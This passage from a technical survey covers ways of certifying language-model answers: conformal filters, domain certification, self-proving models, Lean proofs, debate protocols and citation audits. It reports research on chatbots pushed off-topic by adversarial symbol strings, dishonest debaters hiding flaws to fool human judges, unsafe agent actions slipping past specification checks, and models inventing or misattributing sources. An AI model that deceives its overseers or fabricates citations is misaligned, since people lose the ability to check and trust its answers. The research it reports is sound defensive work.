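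One remedy is to keep adjusting the filter. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple update after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the error level the system uses for question t, and errₜ is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The step size γ controls how much the level changes after each answer. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each wrong answer lowers the level by 0.009 and makes the filter stricter, while each right answer raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one answer in ten is wrong.

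Adding up the updates gives a guarantee for the whole sequence. After T questions and E errors, the level has changed by 0.01 × (0.1T − E). If the system abstains whenever the level is zero or below, it cannot make another error until the level rises above zero, so the level never falls below −0.009. Since the level starts at 0.1, E is at most 0.1T + 10.9. The system makes at most 110 errors in the first 1,000 questions and 1,010 in the first 10,000, even if an adversary chooses the questions.

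This limits the total number of errors but doesn't control when they occur. The system could answer a hundred questions correctly and then get ten wrong in a row, or make all its mistakes on one topic. A larger step size helps the system react sooner to a change but makes the filter swing more between strict and lenient. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) often calibrates on only the most recent scores, which also helps the system keep up. Another version, described in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), runs several copies with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have recently done well.

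All these updates require feedback on whether each answer was right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone has to check the claims in a biography. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography for this, so checking 10,000 would cost $40,000 at that rate, and each check would come after the user had read the text.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies systems that receive only partial feedback and reports tests on streams of 30,000 questions that switch between two datasets. But Kotte's proof still applies, so feedback on answered questions alone is not enough if the questions can change arbitrarily.

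### Limits that hold for every prompt

Some limits hold for each prompt separately, even one written to break the system, but they restrict an answer's topic and don't guarantee its truth. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health chatbot that refuses to help a user with tax fraud, but complies when the user adds a string of symbols that defeats its training.

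Their method, VALID, checks each reply with a second, much smaller language model, called the guide. The guide has learned only from text on the permitted subject, and it never sees the user's prompt. For a prompt x, the system works as follows:

1. The main model writes a reply y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability that the main model gives this reply to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same text.
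3. It shows the reply if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where the operator chooses k. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it abstains.

The limit follows directly from step 3. If a text fails the test for a given prompt, the system never shows it in reply to that prompt. If it passes, the main model produces it on any one attempt with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Over T attempts,

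P(the system shows y, given x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side does not contain x, so the limit is the same for every prompt.

Suppose k is 3, so the system accepts a sentence only if the main model gives each token, on average, at most eight times the probability that the guide does. An attacker gets the main model to write a 20-token sentence about tax fraud. The main model gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the guide gives each 0.01, so the ratio is 50 and the system rejects the sentence. To get it accepted, the attacker would need a prompt for which the main model gives each token a probability of at most 0.08. The chance of the model writing the whole sentence would then be at most 0.08²⁰, or about 10⁻²². If the guide gives each token of a medical sentence a probability of 0.2, the limit is 1.6, which has no effect because no probability exceeds 1.

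The limit applies to one exact text at a time, and there are a vast number of ways to write about tax fraud. The limits for all off-topic texts of 20 tokens add up to about 10¹⁸ times the total probability that the guide assigns to those texts, which is rarely useful. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that this sum is impractical to compute, and instead report the highest limit among a collection of off-topic texts.

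By one estimate, a service with ten requests per second would need to limit the probability of a forbidden response to about 10⁻⁹ per request to keep such responses to one a year. If 1,000 texts were forbidden instead of one, the limit for each would have to be 1,000 times lower.

In the medical test, the main model was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. When the probability of producing each off-topic text in the test collection was limited to 10⁻⁵, the system rejected 15% of valid medical answers. Emde and colleagues also tested the system on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted a question as answered correctly only if the model chose the right option and the system accepted the full reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% without the filter to 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

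Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, point out that a guide trained from scratch on a limited amount of medical text models language poorly. Their method, PRISM, starts with an existing model of about a billion parameters and trains it further on both medical and off-topic examples. PRISM-GA, one version, raises the probability of the medical examples and lowers the probability of the off-topic ones. PRISM-BC, another version, turns the guide into a classifier that scores whether a text is medical. The limit can be derived for any positive score that does not depend on the prompt, so G(y) does not have to be a probability.

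On real chatbot conversations from a source absent from the training data, VALID had to reject over half of the valid medical answers to give any meaningful limit. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC could do so while rejecting fewer than 20%. The PubMedQA results were:

| Method | Score at a limit of 10⁻⁵ | Score at a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, as reported by Emde and colleagues | 66.7% | 47.7% |
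| VALID, as reported by Zhang and colleagues | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two papers' results for VALID differ greatly, possibly because the papers used different off-topic texts. PRISM-GA looks much better than VALID in Zhang and colleagues' test, but no better when compared with VALID's original results. PRISM-BC's score is almost as high as the unfiltered score of 72.5%.

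None of these limits concerns whether an answer is true or even fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that is allowed to say "Once a year" because that is a sensible answer to "How often is a tax report due?" The guide does not take the prompt as input, so it would treat the same reply as equally acceptable if the user had asked how often to shower.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the guides on false medical answers. They reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. VALID's score ranked true answers above false ones 80% of the time, compared with 84% for an ordinary small model with no special training and 92% for PRISM-BC. Both methods still placed only weak limits on false answers. On a logarithmic scale, VALID typically reduced the probability of false medical text by 2, compared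 with 155 for off-topic text. PRISM-BC's typical reductions were 6 for false medical text and over 3,000 for off-topic text.

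## Can a model attach a proof that a program can check?

The statistical guarantees for text depend on labelled examples that resemble the new question, and most of these guarantees describe an average over many answers. A model can instead attach a proof to each answer and pass both to a checker, a program that accepts only valid proofs. The user must trust the checker but not the model, which could be badly trained or even deliberately misleading. If the model fails to produce a valid proof, the system withholds the answer, so abstention requires no confidence score or calibration set.

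### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists judge such a checker, usually called a verifier, by two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept every correct answer. Soundness means that the verifier rejects wrong answers, no matter who produced them or how much computing power they had. Both properties hold for every question, not just on average.

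A verifier that makes random choices may occasionally accept a wrong answer. The highest probability of this is its soundness error, s. Suppose a model multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and reports the product C. Freivalds' check picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list and then A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times the same list. If C contains even one wrong entry, the two results differ at least half the time, so s is at most 1/2. Ten independent checks reduce s to less than 0.1%. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each check takes about three million multiplications, while ordinary multiplication of A and B takes a billion.

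*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to language models. A self-proving model answers a question and then responds to any queries from a verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. People write each verifier for one type of question and have to prove that it is sound. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the share of questions on which the verifier accepts its answer. Like an answer rate, verifiability is an average over questions and may fall if the questions change. The soundness of each accepted answer does not depend on that average. The definition can also allow several correct answers to the same question, which the short certificates for classifiers could not.

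### Proving a greatest common divisor

Their test case was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and attaches the coefficients 1 and −1 as a proof. The verifier checks that:

- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53
- 53 divides 212 (four times)
- 53 divides 159 (three times)

The last two lines show that 53 is a common divisor. The first line shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53.

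A wrong answer cannot pass. 51 fails because it doesn't divide 212. 1 divides both numbers, but no coefficients can produce it, since every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The coefficients are often less obvious than in this example. For 46 and 39, the answer is 1 and the coefficients are −11 and 13, because −506 + 507 = 1. The check still takes only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

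Amit and colleagues used two methods to train a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Transcript learning trains the model to reproduce complete records of accepted proofs. These records are easy to produce here because an extended version of Euclid's algorithm computes the coefficients. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The model learns nothing from rejected attempts, so this method has to start with a model that already succeeds fairly often.

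They also tried adding some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training records, so that the model writes out part of its working before the coefficients.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

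(The paper's text gives 79.3% instead of 78.3% for the third row.) Out of 1,000 questions, the model in the second row proves about 603 answers. Of the other 397 answers, 12 are wrong and 385 are right but unproved. A user who accepts only proved answers avoids every error but loses more than a third of the right answers. With working included, the user loses about 26 right answers. Training runs with working were also much shorter, at roughly 75 minutes each, compared with over a month for the run with verifier feedback.

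Every new type of question needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. Developers now widely use a related kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks a model's answers during training. This can raise average accuracy, but a user gets a guarantee about a particular answer only if a sound verifier also checks that answer.

### What a proof in Lean guarantees

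Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel checks each proof against its theorem, so a single verifier can serve many areas of mathematics. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof accepted by the kernel establishes its statement, and nobody has to read the proof. If a model fails to find a proof, the statement may still be true.

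In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very strongly only for a short time. The proof also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension. According to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and later published both.

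A mathematician who has checked the formal statement can therefore be confident that the conjecture is true before understanding why. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes OpenAI's manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For a physics result announced at the same time, OpenAI relied on expert reviewers instead of Lean.

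An earlier release gives some idea of what Lean adds. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

A user who receives a Lean proof also has to check what it assumes, because its authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add axioms of their own. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reports that Anthropic's AI-generated proof of that theorem passes this check because it uses only Lean's standard axioms. The kernel is also software and can contain mistakes. In August 2026, one of Lean's developers published an account of a soundness bug in it.

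A certificate can be harder to obtain when Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote and audited the formal statements, and the models were given proofs in ordinary language to translate into Lean. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and intermediate results.

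### Proofs about programs

Lean can also check proofs that a program meets a specification, a formal statement of what its output must satisfy. Such a proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone tried.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a model could prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, it allows a program that takes a year to finish or sends the list to a third party.

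A proof therefore moves the risk from the program to the specification. This helps when the specification is much shorter than the program and easier to read, as it is for sorting. It helps less when the user wants something vague, such as a pleasant website.

### The specification gap

In mathematics, too, a certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026).

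According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. If a translator left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But if the translator added the assumption that a, b and c are all equal, the statement would be true and easy to prove, because 2aⁿ is never equal to aⁿ. Lean would accept the proof even though the statement is not Fermat's theorem. The kernel therefore protects against some translations that claim more than the original theorem, but not against those that claim less.

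Asher used AI agents to compare Anthropic's proof with the papers it draws on. The final statement was the standard one, although some intermediate results were narrower than those in the papers or used different definitions. None of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error.

Such differences matter more to someone who wants to know whether the written proof is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) compares the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and reports that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in ordinary language. This need not cast doubt on the theorem, because a Lean proof of the right statement establishes it regardless of the accompanying text. But the Lean proof then doesn't certify the written argument, which could contain a mistake.

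Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Their result concerns all possible texts, so people can still check a particular statement. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), for example, involves a paper's author in translating it into Lean.

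The share of unfaithful formal statements in OpenAI's release of 6 October is unknown. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems in the release, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. It noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that nobody had systematically run the tests it recommends for AI-generated Lean code.

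Experts could estimate the share of unfaithful statements in the release by checking a random sample. If they checked 59 statements and found all of them faithful, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the statements in the release were unfaithful. Someone interested in a single theorem would again be relying on an average, unless they checked that statement themselves.

### Certifying the computations around a model

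Most answers in ordinary language have no formal statement to prove, but a system may perform computations on them whose results can be proved. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, May 2026) proposes certifying these computations instead of the model. Suppose a system splits an answer into 20 equally important claims and finds that retrieved documents support 19 of them and contradict one. Lean can prove that the support score is 95%, but not that the documents are accurate or that another model compared them correctly with the claims.

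The first of the pipeline's three kinds of certificate concerns contradictions. One of Koomullil's examples is a recommendation with a support score of 95%, in which the one bad claim is that a patient's kidneys work well enough for a drug. The drug's label, which the system has retrieved, contradicts this. The pipeline therefore adds up contradictory evidence separately and blocks the answer if the total exceeds a limit. Another procedure can then return the most valuable set of claims that still qualifies for a certificate, much as conformal factuality trims an answer.

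In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, this check caught all the planted contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A simpler check based on text similarity caught them all only by wrongly blocking 26.6%. The result is promising, but Koomullil revised the hypotheses several times before the final test, and planted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones.

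The second kind of certificate covers rewording. Many systems search for documents by turning a question into an embedding, and a paraphrase can change which documents they find. The certificate guarantees a limit on how far any paraphrase from a fixed list can move the embedding. It also requires changes of meaning to move the embedding further than paraphrases do, because otherwise the limit would not be useful. This requirement was met for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short queries, so the certificate would often be unavailable for the kind of question people type into a search box.

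The third covers actions by AI agents. Each action, such as deleting a file, has conditions that must hold before and after it, and Lean checks them before the action goes ahead. In a test file system, these checks blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, short of Koomullil's 95% target, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The checks blocked no legitimate deletions. The other 33% of unsafe actions got through with valid proofs because the specification lacked the conditions to rule them out. The log showed which conditions to add, but adding them helps only with attacks that someone has already noticed.

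### Debate with a human judge

Some questions have no formal specification, such as whether a legal contract is fair. A person can judge small parts of the contract but may not have time to read all of it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a solution in 2018. One model argues for an answer and another argues against it, and they narrow the disagreement until a person can settle it. For example, two models that disagree about a large change to a program might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library it uses, which a person can look up.

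A dishonest model can defeat this by making the mistake in its argument hard to find. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains one. Both models can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so the claim about at least one range must be false. But finding out which one means finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do this when the number is the product of two very large primes. The honest model can therefore determine that the argument is wrong but can't identify the false claim.

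Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different jobs. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator only assigns probabilities. After the estimator has given a probability for the main claim, each round has three steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
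2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a person judges a claim directly. The prover earns a reward when the new probabilities, or the person's judgement, show that the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named.

The prover can't gain from an error that it can't find. Suppose it makes four subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each a 25% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover hides a mistake in the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about six points.

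However, the estimator can also defeat an honest argument by doubting every part of it a little. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, the statement that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then gives at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be right, ρ is 100, so the same 1% chance of error in each step allows up to a 100% chance of error in the conclusion, and the protocol rejects the argument even when it is correct.

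The 2025 version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, and the amount it needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. The main factor in the bound is about 4,000 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten.

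Even with all these assumptions, soundness holds only on average over questions. The theorem implies that if training reaches a particular kind of equilibrium, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly. This would be a good reason to trust the training method, but it would not certify any individual answer.

### Proofs with one model and few human judgements

Debate also assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) showed how to use a single model instead. They treat a task as a computation that sometimes needs a person's judgement, and look for proofs that a person can check with far fewer judgements than the task needs. Such proofs are called "doubly efficient" because the model's work must be feasible and the verifier's work must be much smaller.

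No such method works for every task. If the result depends on every single judgement being right, the verifier has to repeat them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the judgements change. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 judgements and stays the same if up to 1% of them change. To produce a false result, the model has to misreport more than 100. If it commits to all its reported judgements before a person rechecks 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one false report is about 95%. The full protocols are more complicated because one judgement can determine which question comes next.

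This condition rules out the strictest test for a long answer, that every claim must be true. If an answer makes thirty claims, changing the judgement on one can change the verdict, so the reviewer has to check all thirty. Requiring 75% of the claims to be true is more suitable, as long as the actual share is not close to 75%.

Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a protocol for a computation that consults a database, which they convert into a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs just one query, but the guarantee holds only for models with limited computing power.

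### Reviewers who make mistakes

The debate and single-model protocols treat human judgements as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) analyses a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes. The reviewer asks the model for details and checks them, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails and accepting it after enough checks pass.

The number of checks needed depends on q, the highest probability that a correctly done check passes a false claim, and c, the lowest probability that the reviewer does a check correctly. A false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). For Freivalds' check of a matrix product, q is 1/2. If c is 98%, this limit is 51%, and five checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most about 3.5%. If the product is right and the model always answers adequately, the reviewer accepts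 it at least 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

Their main example works less well with these numbers. A model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements at random, such as whether a speaker has two sessions at once. With 20 requirements, a single conflict and the same reviewer, it takes 60 checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. If each check of a good schedule has a 2% chance of failing by mistake, it passes all 60 only 30% of the time. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would be better, because it would catch the conflict 98% of the time and accept a good schedule 67% of the time. Random checks are most useful when one mistake causes a large share of the possible checks to fail, as it does for matrices.

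Unlike the guarantee for debate, this one limits the chance of accepting any particular false claim, whatever the model outputs. But someone has to justify q and c for each task, and c has to hold even for output chosen to confuse the reviewer. An earlier experiment cited by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc gives reason to be cautious about c. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

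The paper's simulations used a second language model to review answers to difficult questions from two benchmarks. The answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations give no estimate of c for human reviewers.

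## Can cited sources serve as a certificate for ordinary prose?

Most answers in ordinary language can be given with sources, though few can be given with a Lean proof. To serve as a certificate, a source has to be short enough to read, checkable by someone who doesn't trust the model, and sufficient to establish the claim. The few training examples that prove a classifier's prediction meet all three conditions if the proof's assumptions hold. A bare link to a 200-page medical guideline does not, because the reader has to find the relevant sentence.

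A citation establishes a claim only if the source exists, supports the claim and is right. Whether the model relied on the source is a separate question. Suppose a model writes that human cells have 48 chromosomes and cites a biology textbook from 1940. Textbooks of that time gave this number, so the source exists and supports the claim, and the model may well have relied on it. But the correct number is 46, as biologists discovered in the 1950s. A second textbook from 1940 would probably repeat the mistake.

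### Sources that do not exist

Programs can check fairly well whether a source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models and research agents gave in answer to 100 queries. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so the models had probably invented them. (A real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.)

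With a link-checking tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the share of dead links in their answers from 5–6% to below 1%. The tool could not classify 10–20% of links, often because websites block automated visits.

### HalluHard

A working link may lead to a page that does not support the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) measures how often this happens. The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

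Outside programming, the judging system samples up to five claims from each answer, looks for the source cited for each claim and reads the relevant parts of its full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source does not exist, if the model got the source's details wrong, or if the source does not support the claim. On about 120 claims, the system agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about the reference and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the system looks for invented packages and functions instead, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

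The failure rates for the two models tested both with and without web search were:

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

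Search eliminated most invented sources. On the research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. But the real sources often did not support the claims. With search, 52.6% of GPT-5.2's claims failed, and 6.4% had a faulty reference. The remaining 46.2% failed despite having a real source, which is about half of the 93.6% of claims that had one. The same calculation for Claude gives about a quarter.

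In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. In fact, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs they found through search, which made it hard to verify details. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

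### Citations in research reports

A 2023 audit of commercial search engines that write their own answers found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026). More recent results for long research reports are not clearly better. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 queries. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the stated facts only 39% to 77% of the time.

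More searching made the citations less accurate. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models may have matched some facts to the wrong pages. Some of the errors may also come from the test, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the origin of such errors in three open-source research systems, in which several agents search, take notes and write the report. Citations supported 59%, 29% and 7% of the sentences that needed them. The 7% system ran on a small model and often attached an invented statistic to a real source. In the 29% system, some citations pointed to the system's own notes instead of the original documents. In a separate test on 50 queries,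 the best system's share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when its main agent received passages copied from the sources instead of another agent's notes.

### Statistical guarantees about sources

A conformal threshold can limit how many unsupported citations go unnoticed. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to score how well each passage supports its claim. The standard conformal method then sets a threshold from the scores of a calibration set containing only citations that people have labelled as unsupported. The system flags every new citation that scores at or below this threshold. With α = 0.1, it has at least a 90% chance of flagging an unsupported citation.

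The guarantee does not limit false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and the system flags 90 of those along with 300 supported ones. The reader has 610 unflagged citations, of which 10 are unsupported, and someone has to check the other 390. The guarantee also assumes that new unsupported citations are no harder to detect than those in the calibration set, so a new subject may require new labels.

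Human labels matter here because automatic checkers disagree. When Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers, the measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to 18%. Most of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. Studies that use different checkers can therefore report very different error rates for equally reliable systems.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that returns one set of passages supporting a claim and another refuting it. Each set includes the relevant evidence with probability at least 1 − α. Both do so with probability at least 1 − 2α, because the chance that at least one set fails is no more than the sum of their individual failure probabilities. The guarantee does not cover the verdict the system reaches from this evidence.

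Some questions need several documents, because one search finds a name that the system then has to look up. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from September 2026, applies conformal factuality to such questions. The system searches up to three times, using what it has found to rewrite the query, then writes an answer. To score a claim, it multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and takes the highest product.

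In this guarantee, "supported" is a label from a language model, which classifies each calibration claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or false based on the question, a reference answer and the retrieved documents. The guarantee is only that, with probability at least 1 − α, this model would label every remaining claim as supported. The documents may still be wrong, and nothing links a claim to the specific document that proves it. The similarity score is also a crude measure of support. A page about a painter born in 1881 would probably score almost as high for the claim "born in 1883" as for the correct one.

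The test used two models and 60 questions from each of three collections, split in half at random 100 times. At the 95% target, 96% to 97% of answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But the 96% to 97% includes the many answers that the filter left empty. Among answers that kept some text, 72% to 95% were fully supported. The 72% is very rough, because only about three of the 30 test answers in each split kept any text.

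### Exact quotation

The strictest kind of citation quotes the exact words that support a claim. The quotation is a short certificate, and a program can check it by searching the source. This check is sound in the same sense as a proof checker, because it rejects any quotation that isn't in the source. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 93.5% of the 5.2 million quotations it checked about plants and animals appeared word for word in the source text.

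Finding a quotation in the cited source does not show that it supports the claim, as *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out. Numbers are especially easy to misuse. *Beyond fabrication* describes experiment records with thousands of entries, where the same value often appears for different quantities, so finding "0.92" in the records doesn't confirm that a paper's reported accuracy of 0.92 is correct.

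Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured the difference between quoting a source accurately and proving a claim with it. They gave 14 models 222 questions, along with sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to follow every claim with an exact quotation. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. Its judgments agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.86 and 0.81).

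| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | Including support found elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the failures were claims that added a detail missing from the quotation. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to prevent pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. In other cases, a model turned "should" into "must" or extended advice for people with diabetes to all patients.

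For the last column, another model searched the sections for the missing support. The guidelines did support most of Claude Opus 5's claims, so the problem was mainly its choice of quotations. Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them, but a gap remained.

If a claim is only that a guideline recommends a certain dose, quoting the recommendation comes close to proving it. The remaining risk is that the quotation leaves out necessary context, as when someone copies "the drug is safe" from a sentence that begins "Doctors once believed that". In two of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, 4% and 6% of the passages copied word for word failed a check against the full page for this reason.

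To support an inference, a text must quote sources for the premises, and the reader must be able to check the step from the premises to the conclusion. If one quotation shows that a painter was born in 1881 and another that she moved to Paris in 1904, the reader can work out that she was 22 or 23 when she moved, but not that she moved to escape her debts.

Summaries are harder to certify because they often depend on what the source leaves out. To check "most trials found no benefit", the reader has to know that the model counted all the trials. Confirming "the guideline does not mention aspirin" requires the whole guideline, although a single quotation can disprove it.

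### Did the model rely on the source?

A reader who has confirmed that a reliable source supports a claim does not need to know whether the model used that source, just as a Lean proof is valid however the model found it. Whether the model used the source matters more to readers who do not check and take the citation as a sign that the claim came from a good source.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, relied on the passages it cited. The model answered questions from five passages. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon,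 the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained to find correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain words from the claim, so the model may have been following the instruction to cite the passages.

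Citations may also depend on superficial matches in another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) altered the model's internal activity to find the parts that control whether it adds a citation, and found that this choice relies heavily on simple cues, such as whether the same name appears in both texts.

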